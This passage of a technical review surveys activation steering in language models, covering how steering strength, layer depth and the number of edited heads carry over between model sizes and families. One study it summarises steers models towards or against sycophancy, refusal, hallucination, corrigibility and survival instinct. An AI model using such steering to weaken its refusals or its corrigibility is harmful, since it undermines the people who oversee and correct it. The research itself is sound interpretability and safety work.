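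The sigmoid held less reliably. To measure the curves, the team sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether each answer expressed the concept. Most curves had the predicted shape, but they were erratic in early layers, less consistent on Llama 2, and less clean for hard concepts such as lying than for easy ones such as joy. At some layers and strengths, the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the answers degenerated.

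Measurement caused part of the problem. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from the judging model counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction, with examples of what should not count, removed most of that rise. Researchers comparing two models could mistake an artefact like this for a difference between the models' best strengths.

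### When the answer also has to make sense

The judging model in those tests accepted any word related to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the curve could stay high after the text had become useless. A useful answer must express the concept and still respond to the prompt.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, required both. They generated 1.4 million steered answers with Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and had a language model label each answer as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. They excluded cases where the unsteered answer already expressed the concept. In every model, as strength increased, the share of too weakly steered answers fell steadily, the share of too strongly steered answers rose steadily, and the success rate rose and then fell.

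Across the strengths tested, difference-of-means steering succeeded in only 16% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. It succeeded least often for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, at 9% to 12%, compared with 20% to 30% for more abstract features such as asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona.

The workable range of strengths differed substantially between concepts, in both position and width. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took steering from too weak to too strong, while others allowed a broad range. Prompts made less difference than concepts did. In Fan and colleagues' formula, strength multiplies an unscaled difference of means, so these results are already in multiples of the contrast. Even in these units, the best strength differs between concepts within one model.

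### A nearly perfect curve across seven models

The most regular dose-response curves come from work on temporal horizon, meaning how far into the future a situation extends. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 12B. Some prompts named the time, with phrases such as "this afternoon" or "in five years", while others implied it through details such as seasonal utility costs or an estate plan.

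They raised a steering coefficient from 0 to 1, which apparently moved the activation from the short-term average to the long-term average. A linear classifier at the final layer estimated the probability that the model was representing a long horizon. They fitted a logistic curve for each layer of each model under both kinds of prompt, 468 fits in all. The median *R*² was 0.99999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

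| Median over models and layers | Explicit time | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "long" at coefficient 0 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Coefficient at which the probability reaches 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Steepness of the curve | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| Probability of "long" at coefficient 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that a linear classifier's probability is itself a logistic function of the activation's position along one direction. If the later layers pass the push on roughly in proportion to its size, the result has to be close to logistic. The fits therefore suggest that the push's effect at the final layer is nearly proportional to its size, at least over this range. They don't show that the model's text would change along the same curve, because the measurement did not involve generated text.

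Steepness varied much more than the quality of the fit. With explicit prompts, median steepness rose from 10.7 in the first quarter of the layers to 34.1 in the last. The change in coefficient needed to raise the probability of "long" from 10% to 90% therefore fell from about 0.41 at early layers to 0.13 at late ones. An error in a transferred coefficient that has little effect at an early layer could change the model's answer at a late one.

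In the Qwen3 models, the coefficient at which the probability reached 0.5 was roughly the same from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, while the maximum steepness tended to increase. We would expect a similar halfway point across sizes if the natural contrast were the right unit. But this is weak evidence, because a coefficient of 0 stands for short and 1 for long in every model, so the halfway point has to lie somewhere between them. Gupta and Shenk also did not measure damage along this curve, so we can't tell from it whether the upper limit on strength changes with size.

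Gemma 2 2B was an exception. With implied times, it gave "long" a probability of 0.93 before any steering, so there was no halfway point. A model's starting tendency can mean that a strength setting has almost no effect, whatever unit we express it in.

### How much strength a loss budget allows

In practice, people look for the strongest effect they can get with acceptable side effects. Deepanshu Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* made that tradeoff explicit. It tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

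Raj first chose a layer for each behaviour and model by its effect on behaviour alone. The strength came next:

1. Steer at that layer with coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure the change in behaviour.
2. At each coefficient, measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense continuations).
3. Compute a 95% confidence interval for each change, and keep only the coefficients for which the lower end of every interval stays within the loss budget.
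4. Of those, take the coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if none helps.
5. Fix the choice and test it on new questions, for both behaviour and accuracy.

The budgets allowed accuracy to fall by 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases for each budget. A setting survived if, on the new questions, its effect on behaviour was clearly above zero and the loss of accuracy on all three tests was still within budget.

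| Loss budget | Cases with any steering | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across the 109 distinct settings, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by about as much on the new questions (0.124 on average) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Most failures at the strictest budget came from lost accuracy. Of the 24 settings at that budget, 23 still changed behaviour, but only 9 kept their accuracy within 1 point.

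Some of those failures may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. MMLU and HellaSwag each had 1,500 new questions. If steering changes 5% of the model's answers between right and wrong, with as many gains as losses, the true change in accuracy is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.1 points below zero, which breaks a 1-point budget. With so few settings, it is also hard to say which model tolerates steering best. Mistral had the best record under a 1-point budget, with 4 of 5 settings surviving, and the worst under a 3-point budget, with 8 of 14.

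The direction of the learned vectors mattered as well as their length. Random vectors had almost no effect on the target behaviour, whether they had the same length as the learned vectors or Raj had adjusted them to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Two vectors can therefore match in relative strength, or in how much they change the output overall, and still have very different effects on the target behaviour.

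Relative strength was a better guide to damage. For the settings chosen at the 3-point budget, Raj measured how much worse each model became at predicting Wikipedia text. The rank correlation between relative strength and the added loss was 0.819 over all 56 cases, so pushes that were stronger relative to the stream generally did more damage. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test the square law, because a rank correlation only compares orderings.

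The size of the damage was less uniform across models. The ordinary linear correlation was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model, but only 0.63 when Raj pooled them. Pooling can lower the correlation like this when the same relative strength does more damage in one model than in another. Side effects also depended on the layer. When Raj steered each behaviour at a fixed relative strength of 0.20 and measured the others, the average side effect was about 0.036 at 42% of the way up the network, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested.

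A setting that stayed within budget on the three protected tests could still lower accuracy on others. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 of its problems, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 individual cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

Free-form answers were another weak point. For each behaviour, Raj had a language model score responses to 24 prompts from 0 to 4, with higher scores for responses that showed more of the behaviour.

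| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering worked as intended in both directions only for sycophancy. Llama 3.1 also failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The strengths came from multiple-choice questions, which leave no room for long answers, so they may have been too high for open-ended text in those cases. Someone who transfers a strength to a larger model needs to know which kind of task it came from.

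### What remains after normalization

Dividing by the length of the residual stream removes most of the variation between models. In Lim and colleagues' five models, the pushes chosen for a single behaviour, abstention, differ in length by a factor of almost 600. As fractions of the stream's length, they differ by a factor of 13, or only 1.3 without Gemma 3 12B.

The workable range also depends on factors unrelated to activation length: the concept, the acceptable damage and, to a lesser degree, the prompt. When Raj's procedure allowed a loss of 1 point, it left the model unsteered in 32 of 56 cases, and when it allowed 5 points, it always found a nonzero strength. Even a single model has no one best relative strength until the behaviour, the layer, the kind of task and the acceptable loss are fixed. Once they are, a relative strength borrowed from another model is a reasonable centre for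 a search, but it can be off by a factor of ten, as with Gemma 3. Raj likewise concludes that each model still needs its own selection.

None of these results shows how the best relative strength changes with model size. Raj's models all have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three have a width of 4,096 and the fourth 3,584, so √*d* differs by only 7%, which is too little to detect on a grid with steps of 0.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes but compared the shapes of the curves and did not convert the positions of the peaks to a common unit.

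Any test of how model size affects the best relative strength has to detect that effect despite the leftover variation. Width grows from 1,024 to 5,120 between Qwen3 0.6B and 14B. Over that range, the fixed-length rule predicts that the best relative strength falls by a factor of 2.2, while the fixed-fraction rule predicts no change. A 2.2-fold fall would be noticeable against the 1.3-fold spread among Lim and colleagues' four similar models, but a difference between families as large as Gemma 3's would hide it. The test therefore has to compare models within one family, and it needs to cover several behaviours so that one unusual concept can't determine the result.

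## Does the best layer stay at the same relative depth?

Layers look easier to convert than strengths because relative depth puts every model on the same scale. Layer 13 of 32, for example, is at 0.41. Studies calculate relative depth slightly differently, though. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides by the number of layers minus one, and some code counts layers from 0 and some from 1. Being off by one layer in a 32-layer model changes the relative depth by 0.03, equivalent to 2.5 layers in an 80-layer model.

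### Sizes of one family

The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, where steering worked best about 40% of the way through the 7B, 13B and 70B models. These models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so the best layers were roughly 13, 16 and 32. Reusing the same layer number would fail, since layer 13 is only 16% of the way through the 70B model.

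The figure is approximate, though. If 0.4 could mean 0.35 to 0.45, the best layer in the 70B model could be anywhere from 28 to 36. The sweep also covered only refusal, measured with multiple-choice questions. The best layers for steering towards refusal and away from it were two layers apart in the 7B model, one layer apart in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model. The paper suggests that larger models might allow more precise steering, but three models and one behaviour are too few to establish a trend.

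Other work on Llama models gives similar or slightly lower depths. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B at layer 13 (0.33). On Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues steered towards honesty at layer 26 (0.33) and found layer 29 best for compassion (0.36). *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which examines how models sometimes correct themselves in the middle of a steered answer, reports better results on the same 70B model at layer 33 (0.41) than at layer 50 (0.63), even though the sparse autoencoder came from layer 50. It notes that choosing the layer after seeing the results could introduce bias. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B tends to respond best at layers 12 to 16 of 32 (0.38 to 0.50). The 70B model's lower range may reflect its size, but the behaviours and methods differed too.

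The layers used in two Gemma 2 models are both at a relative depth of 0.48, but the one in the larger model may not have been the best for steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found layer 20 of 42 best in the 9B model. The work on resistance to steering used layer 22 of 46 in the 27B model. Sparse autoencoders for that model existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34, and the experimenters chose layer 22 because it produced the most self-correction.

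The best relative depth was very different in Qwen3, at about 0.8 for all five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues selected the layer and strength for each model on one set of concepts and scored them on another. But they tried only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the best depth was the highest one tested, and the true optimum could be later. In a finer sweep on four models, which went up to 0.9, the strongest effects were also in late layers. The five sizes agree, but only coarsely, because neighbouring grid points are eight layers apart in the 40-layer model.

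In the same experiment, steering seemed to work for fewer concepts when the layer was poorly chosen. With a hand-picked relative depth of 0.67 and a steering vector with the same norm as the residual stream, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed the tests for a specific steering effect, depending on the model. With selected settings, 71% to 100% passed. The two procedures also used different steering strengths and concepts, so the layer doesn't explain the whole gap, although Wu and colleagues consider it the main cause.

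### Different families

*How Far Can You Steer?* offers the best-controlled comparison between model families because Raj used the same seven behaviours and the same questions for every model. Raj first scanned every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, then tested nine layers around the best one with a full range of coefficients. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, it worked best at layers 17 to 19. Scaling layer 13 of a Llama model to the same relative depth in Qwen2.5 gives layer 11, at least six layers too early.

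Three other comparisons also put the steering layer relatively later in Qwen than in Llama. Tan and colleagues swept all layers and chose layer 13 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen1.5 14B, a gap of 0.12 in relative depth. *Belief Dynamics* tested every second layer and found that the best were layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B, again a gap of about 0.12. Lim and colleagues chose layers 13 and 18 in the same two models for abstention, a gap of 0.24.

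Agreement between models on the best layer can also be weak evidence for a constant relative depth. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) tested three models on 15 tasks involving bias, morality and alignment, searching layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32. Steering worked best around layer 14 on nearly all the tasks. But all three models have 32 layers, and two are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so a constant layer index would fit the results equally well.

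*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which measured the probability of a single next word, reports some of the deepest optimal layers. On five kinds of completion, such as arithmetic and opposites, Gemma 2 2B responded best to steering at layers 22 to 24 of 26. In another test, steering Gemma and OLMo 2 1B from answers about London to answers about Paris worked at layer 22 in Gemma and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo, but had no effect at the middle layer of either model.

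*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering was strongest at layer 15 in Phi-4-Multimodal and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, two models that process several kinds of input, such as text and images. The table converts all of these layers to relative depth using the same formula.

| Comparison | Models | Best or chosen layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a family | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | about 13, 16, 32 | about 0.4 in each | *Scaling laws for activation steering* |
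| Within a family | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.3 70B | 12–16; 26–33 | 0.38–0.50; 0.33–0.41 | several studies |
| Within a family | Gemma 2 9B; 27B | 20; 22 | 0.48; 0.48 | *Belief Dynamics*; *Endogenous Resistance* |
| Within a family | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 22 to 32 | about 0.8 in each | Wu and colleagues |
| Between families | Llama 2 7B; Qwen1.5 14B | 13; 21 | 0.41; 0.53 | Tan and colleagues |
| Between families | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B; Qwen2.5 7B | 11–16; 17–19 | 0.34–0.50; 0.61–0.68 | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
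| Between families | Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 9B; Qwen2.5 7B | 12; 20; 14 | 0.38; 0.48; 0.50 | *Belief Dynamics* |
| Between families | Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 9B; Gemma 3 12B; Qwen2.5 7B | 13; 20; 23; 18 | 0.41; 0.48; 0.48; 0.64 | Lim and colleagues |
| Between families | Llama 3.1 8B and a variant; a Mistral 7B variant | about 14 in each | 0.44 | Cui and Chen |
| Between families | Phi-4-Multimodal; Qwen2.5-Omni | 15; 20 | 0.47; 0.71 | *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* |
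| Between families | Gemma 2 2B; OLMo 2 1B | 22–24; 13 | 0.85–0.92; 0.81 | Billa |

### Why the numbers disagree

In all the rows at 0.8 and above, the experimenters scored steering by the probability of particular words. Wu and colleagues, for example, checked whether a Paris vector made words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" more likely than words associated with Tokyo.

Billa explains why this favours late layers. Near the end of the network, little computation remains before the output matrix turns the residual stream into word scores. To a first approximation,

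scores(*h* + *v*) ≈ scores(*h*) + scores(*v*)

so a vector that itself gives "Paris" a high score will raise the probability of "Paris". In the middle of the network, the same concept is present in a form that the output matrix can't read directly. A trained classifier could recognize the relevant answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at early layers did nothing. Billa completed the prompt "Big Ben is located in" with the Paris vector added at two different layers. At layer 13 the text didn't change, and at layer 22 it continued with "the heart of Paris, France".

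Multiple-choice tests also measure a single token, but steering works best on them at middle layers, probably because the letter standing for the behaviour changes from question to question. A sycophancy vector can't work by always raising the score of "A", so it has to act early enough for later layers to match the sycophantic answer to its letter.

A change of readout can therefore look like an effect of size. In the table, the best layer is at a relative depth of 0.85 to 0.92 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.48 in the two larger Gemma 2 models, but only the 2B result comes from single-word completions.

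The best layer also depends on the behaviour, although estimates of how much vary widely. In Raj's experiments, the best layers for the seven behaviours spanned two to four layers within each model. Tan and colleagues found the best layer "remarkably consistent" across many datasets and used one layer per model for all 40 of their datasets. By contrast, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports best layers from 10 to 21 in a Qwen model, 10 to 20 in a Llama model and 8 to 21 in a Mistral model, across only four tasks. It used a different kind of steering vector and ranked layers by how often steering had the opposite of the intended effect. For refusal in Qwen, this happened in 71% of cases even at the best layer, so a layer could rank best even if steering there usually backfired.

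The best layer also varies between individual prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) found the best layer for each input separately in the same two models that Tan and colleagues used. On average, it was 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama 2 7B and 6.5 layers away in Qwen1.5 14B. Choosing the best layer for each input increased steerability by 55% on average, though part of that gain is guaranteed because the best of many layers can't do worse than a fixed one. Since the best layer can vary this much between inputs even when the average is stable, a different mix of test questions could change which layer is best overall.

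The unit of strength can change which layer looks best, even when the behaviour and prompts stay the same. Suppose a push of 20% of the stream's length works equally well at layers 12 and 24, where the stream has lengths of 50 and 150. The right raw strength is then 10 at layer 12 and 30 at layer 24. A search that stops at a raw strength of 20 will favour layer 12, because 20 is too weak for layer 24. If the search uses only a raw strength of 30, it will favour layer 24, because 30 is 60% of the stream's length at layer 12, which is too strong.

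Something like this may have happened with Gemma 2. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the fixed grid of coefficients failed at layer 24 of the 2B model and was too small for most sparse-autoencoder features at layer 36 of 42 in the 9B model. They describe this as a boundary near the output. But Billa, who steered with a full difference of means, found that layer 24 of the 2B model was the best layer for two of five tasks. The two studies also used different readouts and vectors, so the strength unit may be only part of the reason their results differ.

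The range of layers searched can also determine whether the best layer appears to stay at the same relative depth. Hundia and colleagues searched layers 10 to 31 in all three of their models. In Llama 3.1 8B, those layers cover relative depths from 0.31 to 0.97. In Gemma 2 9B, they stop at 0.74, so the search would have missed a best layer at 0.8.

Finally, the best layer depends on how side effects count towards the score. In Raj's tests, steering one behaviour disturbed the others most at a relative depth of 0.42, close to where most behaviours in the Llama and Mistral models responded best. So a score that penalizes side effects might favour another layer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which limits how far activations can move along a direction, chose layers by the tradeoff between safety and capability. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best choice was a band of 16 layers at middle to late depths.

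These differences in method don't fully explain why the best layer's position varies. Raj treated all four models alike and still found that the best layer in Qwen2.5 was about 0.2 later in relative depth than in the others. This points to a real difference between model families, though its cause is unknown.

### Converting layer 13 of 32 to an 80-layer model

If relative depth stays constant, the conversion is

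(13/32) × 80 = 32.5

so the layer to try is 32 or 33. The table shows how far off this would be if the large model behaved like each of the models above.

| If the best relative depth is that of | Relative depth | Layer out of 80 | Distance from 32.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, across seven behaviours | 0.34–0.41 | 27.5 to 32.5 | up to 5 too late |
| Llama and Mistral models, across seven behaviours | 0.34–0.50 | 27.5 to 40 | 5 too late to 7.5 too early |
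| Qwen2.5 7B, across seven behaviours | 0.61–0.68 | 49 to 54 | 16 to 22 too early |
| Qwen3, scored by word probability | 0.8 | 64 | 31.5 too early |

For the 80-layer Llama models, the conversion gives layer 32.5, and the reported layers are 26, 29, about 32 and 33. The converted layer is therefore at most 6.5 layers off and tends to be too late. Steering too late is riskier than steering too early in at least one case. For compassion, the converted layer is only 3.5 layers after Herbster and colleagues' best layer, but it is past layer 30, where strong steering ruined coherence. Someone using the formula on a Llama model should therefore search mainly below the converted layer.

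### Why relative depth might hold, and why it might not

The usual explanation for a stable relative depth is that models of different sizes process text in similar stages. Cui and Chen suggest that early layers process the question, middle layers do the conceptual reasoning, and late layers select an answer letter. Tan and colleagues expect steering to work best at the layer whose level of abstraction matches the target concept. If a deeper model spreads the same stages over more layers, each stage stays at the same relative depth.

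Some evidence supports the idea of shared stages. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports the similarity described in its title for models including Gemma 2B (18 layers) and Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers). The pattern may not be limited to transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) steered two transformers and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a compressed state instead of using standard attention. Steering had the greatest effect at the middle layers in all four models.

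But similar activations don't guarantee that steering works at the same place. Information can remain readable well past the layer where changing it has the most effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that classifiers could read concepts about equally well from any layer more than three-eighths of the way up, with accuracy varying by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* found that, across three architectures, the best layer for reading a concept ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of the way up, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74.

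*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* proposes that steering works only if the layer already contains the relevant information and enough layers remain above it to act on the change. The first condition favours later layers and the second favours earlier ones, so the best layer lies in between. The paper turns this into a formula with two constants, which gave the correct layer, 20, for Qwen2.5-Omni and was one layer off for Phi-4-Multimodal. This is a weak test because the experimenters fitted both constants separately to each model. The constants were 0.54 and 0 for Qwen and 0.24 and 14 for Phi, so values from one model would not have worked for the other. The paper suggests that a third factor, specific to each architecture, sets the earliest depth at which steering takes effect.

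The best layer's relative depth would change if a larger model's extra layers did not lengthen every stage of processing in proportion. Paulo and colleagues describe each layer as making a small update to the model's current prediction, so extra layers might only refine features that a smaller model already has. If the concept forms by layer 13 in every model and the extra layers all come afterwards, the best layer stays at 13. If the extra layers all come before the concept forms, the best layer stays the same number of layers from the output. The table compares these possibilities, starting from a best layer of 13 in a 32-layer model.

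| Where a larger model's extra layers go | Best layer of 40 | Best layer of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly through all stages | 16 | 32.5 |
| After the steering point | 13 | 13 |
| Before the steering point | 21 | 61 |
| *Reported for Llama models* | *13 and about 16* | *26 to 33* |

The even-stretching hypothesis fits the 80-layer models far better than the other two hypotheses do, although most of the reported layers are a little earlier than it predicts, possibly because slightly more of the extra layers come after the steering point. The reported layers in the 40-layer model match two of the hypotheses, so they don't distinguish between those two. The Qwen3 results don't distinguish between the hypotheses either, because a relative depth of 0.8 is about six layers from the output in the smallest of those models and eight in the largest, and a grid of three depths is too coarse to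 detect that difference.

### How much of the search carries over

Within a model family, the range of relative depths to search transfers across model sizes, provided the behaviour and the readout stay the same. In Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, steering has worked best at relative depths of about 0.33 to 0.50, which corresponds to layers 26 to 40 of 80. Testing those 15 layers at five strengths takes 75 runs, compared with 400 for all 80 layers. The formula gives a reasonable starting point within that range, but errors of three to six layers are common enough that it can't replace the search. The evidence outside Llama is thin, with only one coarse grid for Qwen3 and two loosely comparable choices for Gemma 2.

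Across model families, the best relative depth can be predicted only to within a much wider range. For behaviours scored by multiple choice or free text, the depths in the table run from about 0.33 to 0.71. In an 80-layer model, that range covers layers 26 to 57, and testing each layer at five strengths would take 160 runs. When the goal is to make particular words more likely, the search should start at a depth of around 0.8 and continue almost to the output.

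None of these studies measured how far the score falls short of its best when a large model is steered at a layer converted from a small model's best layer. Measuring this would take a full sweep on a small model and another on a large model of the same family, with steering strength expressed relative to the residual stream at every layer. Until someone does this for several behaviours and model families, we can estimate how many layers off the converted layer is, but we can't put an upper bound on the resulting shortfall in score.

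## How many heads, neurons or layers should be edited as a model grows?

Larger models have more parts to edit. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads, while the 70B model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120. Someone who edits 48 heads in the small model could edit either 48 in the large one or the same share, 240. The two options require different edit strengths, because how far the residual stream moves depends on both the number of edits and the size of each.

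### How separate edits add up

Suppose each of *K* edits adds a vector of length *p* to the stream. Let *c* be the average cosine between pairs of these vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The total push then has length

*p* · √(*K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*)

This equals *Kp* when *c* = 1 and √*K* · *p* when *c* = 0. The table sets *p* to 1.

| Average cosine | 48 edits | 240 edits | Growth |
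|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 15.5 | 2.2 times |
| 0.01 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 3.4 times |
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 77.3 | 4.7 times |
| 1 | 48 | 240 | 5 times |

If the edits tend even slightly to point the same way, their total grows almost in proportion to the number of edits. Working out the right strength for 240 heads therefore requires knowing how well the edits line up, as well as how many there are. Researchers can measure this alignment by recording the residual stream with and without steering.

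Many small edits also have a different effect from a few large ones with the same total length. The part that the edits share (the signal) grows in proportion to the number of edits, *K*, while the unrelated parts (the noise) grow only as √*K*, so more edits of equal quality improve the signal-to-noise ratio. But researchers edit the best-ranked heads first, so each further head tends to be worse than the last, and at some point another head adds more noise than signal.

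### Carrying ITI's setting to 13B and 70B

The published setting for inference-time intervention (ITI) on LLaMA-7B edits 48 of 1,024 heads, or 4.7%, at a strength *α* of 15 standard deviations per head. Heads have 128 coordinates in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, so a larger model has more heads of the same width. There is therefore no obvious reason to change the strength of a single edit as the model gets wider, and most of the difficulty is in choosing how many heads to edit.

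| What stays the same | 13B (1,600 heads) | 70B (5,120 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Count and strength | 48 heads, *α* = 15 | 48 heads, *α* = 15 |
| Share of heads and strength | 75 heads, *α* = 15 | 240 heads, *α* = 15 |
| Share of heads and total push, if edits line up | 75 heads, *α* = 9.6 | 240 heads, *α* = 3.0 |
| Share of heads and total push, if edits are unrelated | 75 heads, *α* = 12 | 240 heads, *α* = 6.7 |

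The table assumes that one head's push has the same length in every model's stream, and it ignores the growth of the stream itself. If the stream's length grows as √*d* and the total push should stay a fixed fraction of it, the push has to be 1.41 times as long in the 70B model, and the last two strengths for that model rise to 4.2 and 9.5.

Li and colleagues' test on LLaMA-7B, in which editing every head instead of a smaller group lowered the best *α* from 20 to 5, is a rough check. If the smaller group contained the usual 48 heads, the number of edited heads rose by a factor of 21. The best *α* should then have fallen to 0.9 if the edits lined up and to 4.3 if they were unrelated. The observed value of 5 is close to 4.3, but the added heads were also worse, and if editing them had less effect, *α* would not have had to fall as far.

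### What researchers have used on larger models

The larger models released with ITI keep the number of edited heads the same. One of ITI's inventors, likenneth, released an edited Llama 2 model, *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, with a note about lacking a GPU big enough to edit the larger versions. According to the method's code repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, Justin Ji replicated ITI on a range of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in August 2024. Ji's Hugging Face model card for Llama 2 70B (under the account jujipotle) lists a strength of 15 and the top 48 heads, and refers readers to the original paper for more on these settings.

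That is the same setting as for the 7B model, but it now covers 0.9% of the heads instead of 4.7%. Ji probably carried it over without a new search. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, the documentation for a steering toolkit, lists the same two numbers as defaults but labels them "for LLaMA-7B". Ji's models also depart slightly from the original method because they store the edits as permanent biases, which affect the prompt as well as the answer.

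Work on function vectors raised the count instead. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, wanted a vector that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any examples in the prompt. They built it in three steps:

1. Show the model prompts containing worked examples of the task, and record each head's average output.
2. Show it prompts with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
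3. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

They used 10 heads for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and scaled the count "approximately proportionally" for larger ones.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
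| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

This proportionality was assumed rather than found by a search, but it worked well enough at the model sizes with published averages. Adding the vector about a third of the way up the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that each model could answer when given ten examples. They don't show whether 20 or 300 heads would have worked better in the 70B model.

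In this method, adding heads also changes the steering strength, because the vector is a plain sum of the heads' outputs with no multiplier. If those outputs have similar lengths, going from 20 heads to 100 makes the vector between 2.2 and 5 times as long, while √*d* scaling makes the residual stream only 1.41 times as long. The larger model may therefore have been steered 1.6 to 3.5 times as strongly relative to its residual stream, so we can't tell whether its higher accuracy came from the extra heads or the longer vector.

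Which heads to include matters at least as much as how many. In GPT-J, adding the average state of a whole layer gave 9.5% accuracy, compared with 57.5% from ten selected heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that most heads have a causal effect near zero and a few are influential. It also ranked heads by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats, and almost none of the top 20 were also in the top 20 by causal effect.

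The number of heads to edit transfers between models only if the heads are ranked by the same method. Because so few heads are influential, a threshold might transfer better than a fixed number or share of heads, though none of these studies tried one. For example, an experimenter could edit every head whose effect is at least a tenth of the largest head's effect. The number of heads would then vary by model.

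An optimizer can also choose the count. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) trains one multiplier for each activation vector, with a penalty that pushes unneeded multipliers towards zero. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, this meant 912 trainable numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for a separate steering vector at every layer and token position. On two simple tasks, the multipliers were about as effective as the vectors and changed activations in fewer places. The penalty's weight must then be tuned instead of the count, and it is just as unclear whether that weight transfers between model sizes.

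### Layers as a control

The number of steered layers can also control steering strength. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, make models pay more attention to instructions by multiplying the attention keys of the instruction's tokens. A token's key is a vector the model uses to compute how much other tokens attend to it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the multiplier acted almost like a switch. Accuracy was stable for values from 10 to 100,000, and raising the multiplier beyond about 100 barely changed which words the model chose. Steering more layers, however, changed the output gradually.

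The switch comes from the softmax that turns comparison scores into attention weights. If an instruction token scores 1 and the only other token scores 0.5, the instruction receives 62% of the attention. Multiplying its score by 10 raises that to 99.99%, so a larger multiplier has no noticeable further effect.

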